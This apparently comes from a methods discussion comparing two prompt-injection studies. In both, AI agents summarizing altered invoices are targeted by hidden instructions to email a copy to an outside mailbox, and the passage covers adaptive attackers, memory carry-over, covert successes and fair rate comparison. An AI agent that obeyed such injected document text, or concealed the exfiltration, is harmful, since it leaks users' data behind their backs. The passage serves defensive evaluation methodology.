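| State at the start | empty memory | empty at first, then kept between attempts |
| User's request | complete request for a summary | same |
| Attacker's goal | send a copy to an outside mailbox | same |
| Test cases | 100 altered invoices | same 100 invoices to begin with |
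| Attacker's feedback | none | sees each run and revises the invoice |
| Attempts per invoice | 1 | up to 10 |
| Success | a copy arrives in the mailbox | the model calls the email tool with that address |
| Denominator | all 100 invoices | all 100 invoices |
| Check on success | program reads the mailbox; no errors in 50 hand-checked runs | language model reads the log; 2 errors in 50 hand-checked runs |
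| Input inspection | bookkeepers view the printed page; they accept 80 of the 100 altered invoices and 95 of 100 genuine ones | none |
| Concealment | people read the replies; 9 of the 12 successes are covert | not measured |
| Same tasks with no attack | no copies sent; 90 correct summaries | no copies sent; 88 correct summaries |
| Stored records | logs and mailbox contents | logs and mailbox contents for every attempt |

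The sheet shows that the headline rates count different things, so a rate five times as high for model B doesn't mean that it is five times as vulnerable. Study B's attacker had up to ten attempts, learned from each run and needed only a tool call to succeed. The agent's memory could also have carried text from one attempt to the next.

Because Study B stored every attempt, another researcher can make a fairer comparison using only the first attempts, when both agents had an empty memory and read the same 100 invoices. Suppose that, according to the logs, model B called the email tool in 25 of those runs, and that 15 copies were found in the mailbox. With the same definition of success for both agents, the rates are 12% for model A and 15% for model B. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent samples, the margin of error on that three-point difference is about 9.5 points either way,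 so we can't tell from these data which agent is more vulnerable.

The bookkeepers' judgements from Study A also apply to the first attempts in Study B, because the invoices were identical. If 10 of model A's 12 successes and 11 of model B's 15 came from invoices that the bookkeepers accepted, the joint rates for benign-looking attacks are 10% and 11%. The judgements don't apply to the invoices that Study B's attacker later revised. Bookkeepers would have to judge those too, together with genuine invoices.

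Concealment can also be compared once people have judged the stored replies from Study B's 15 successful first attempts by Study A's rules. The 60% figure has no counterpart in Study A, which never let attackers revise their attempts. To compare the agents on that measure, researchers would have to run Study B's attacker against model A, again allowing ten attempts, with the same feedback and treatment of memory.
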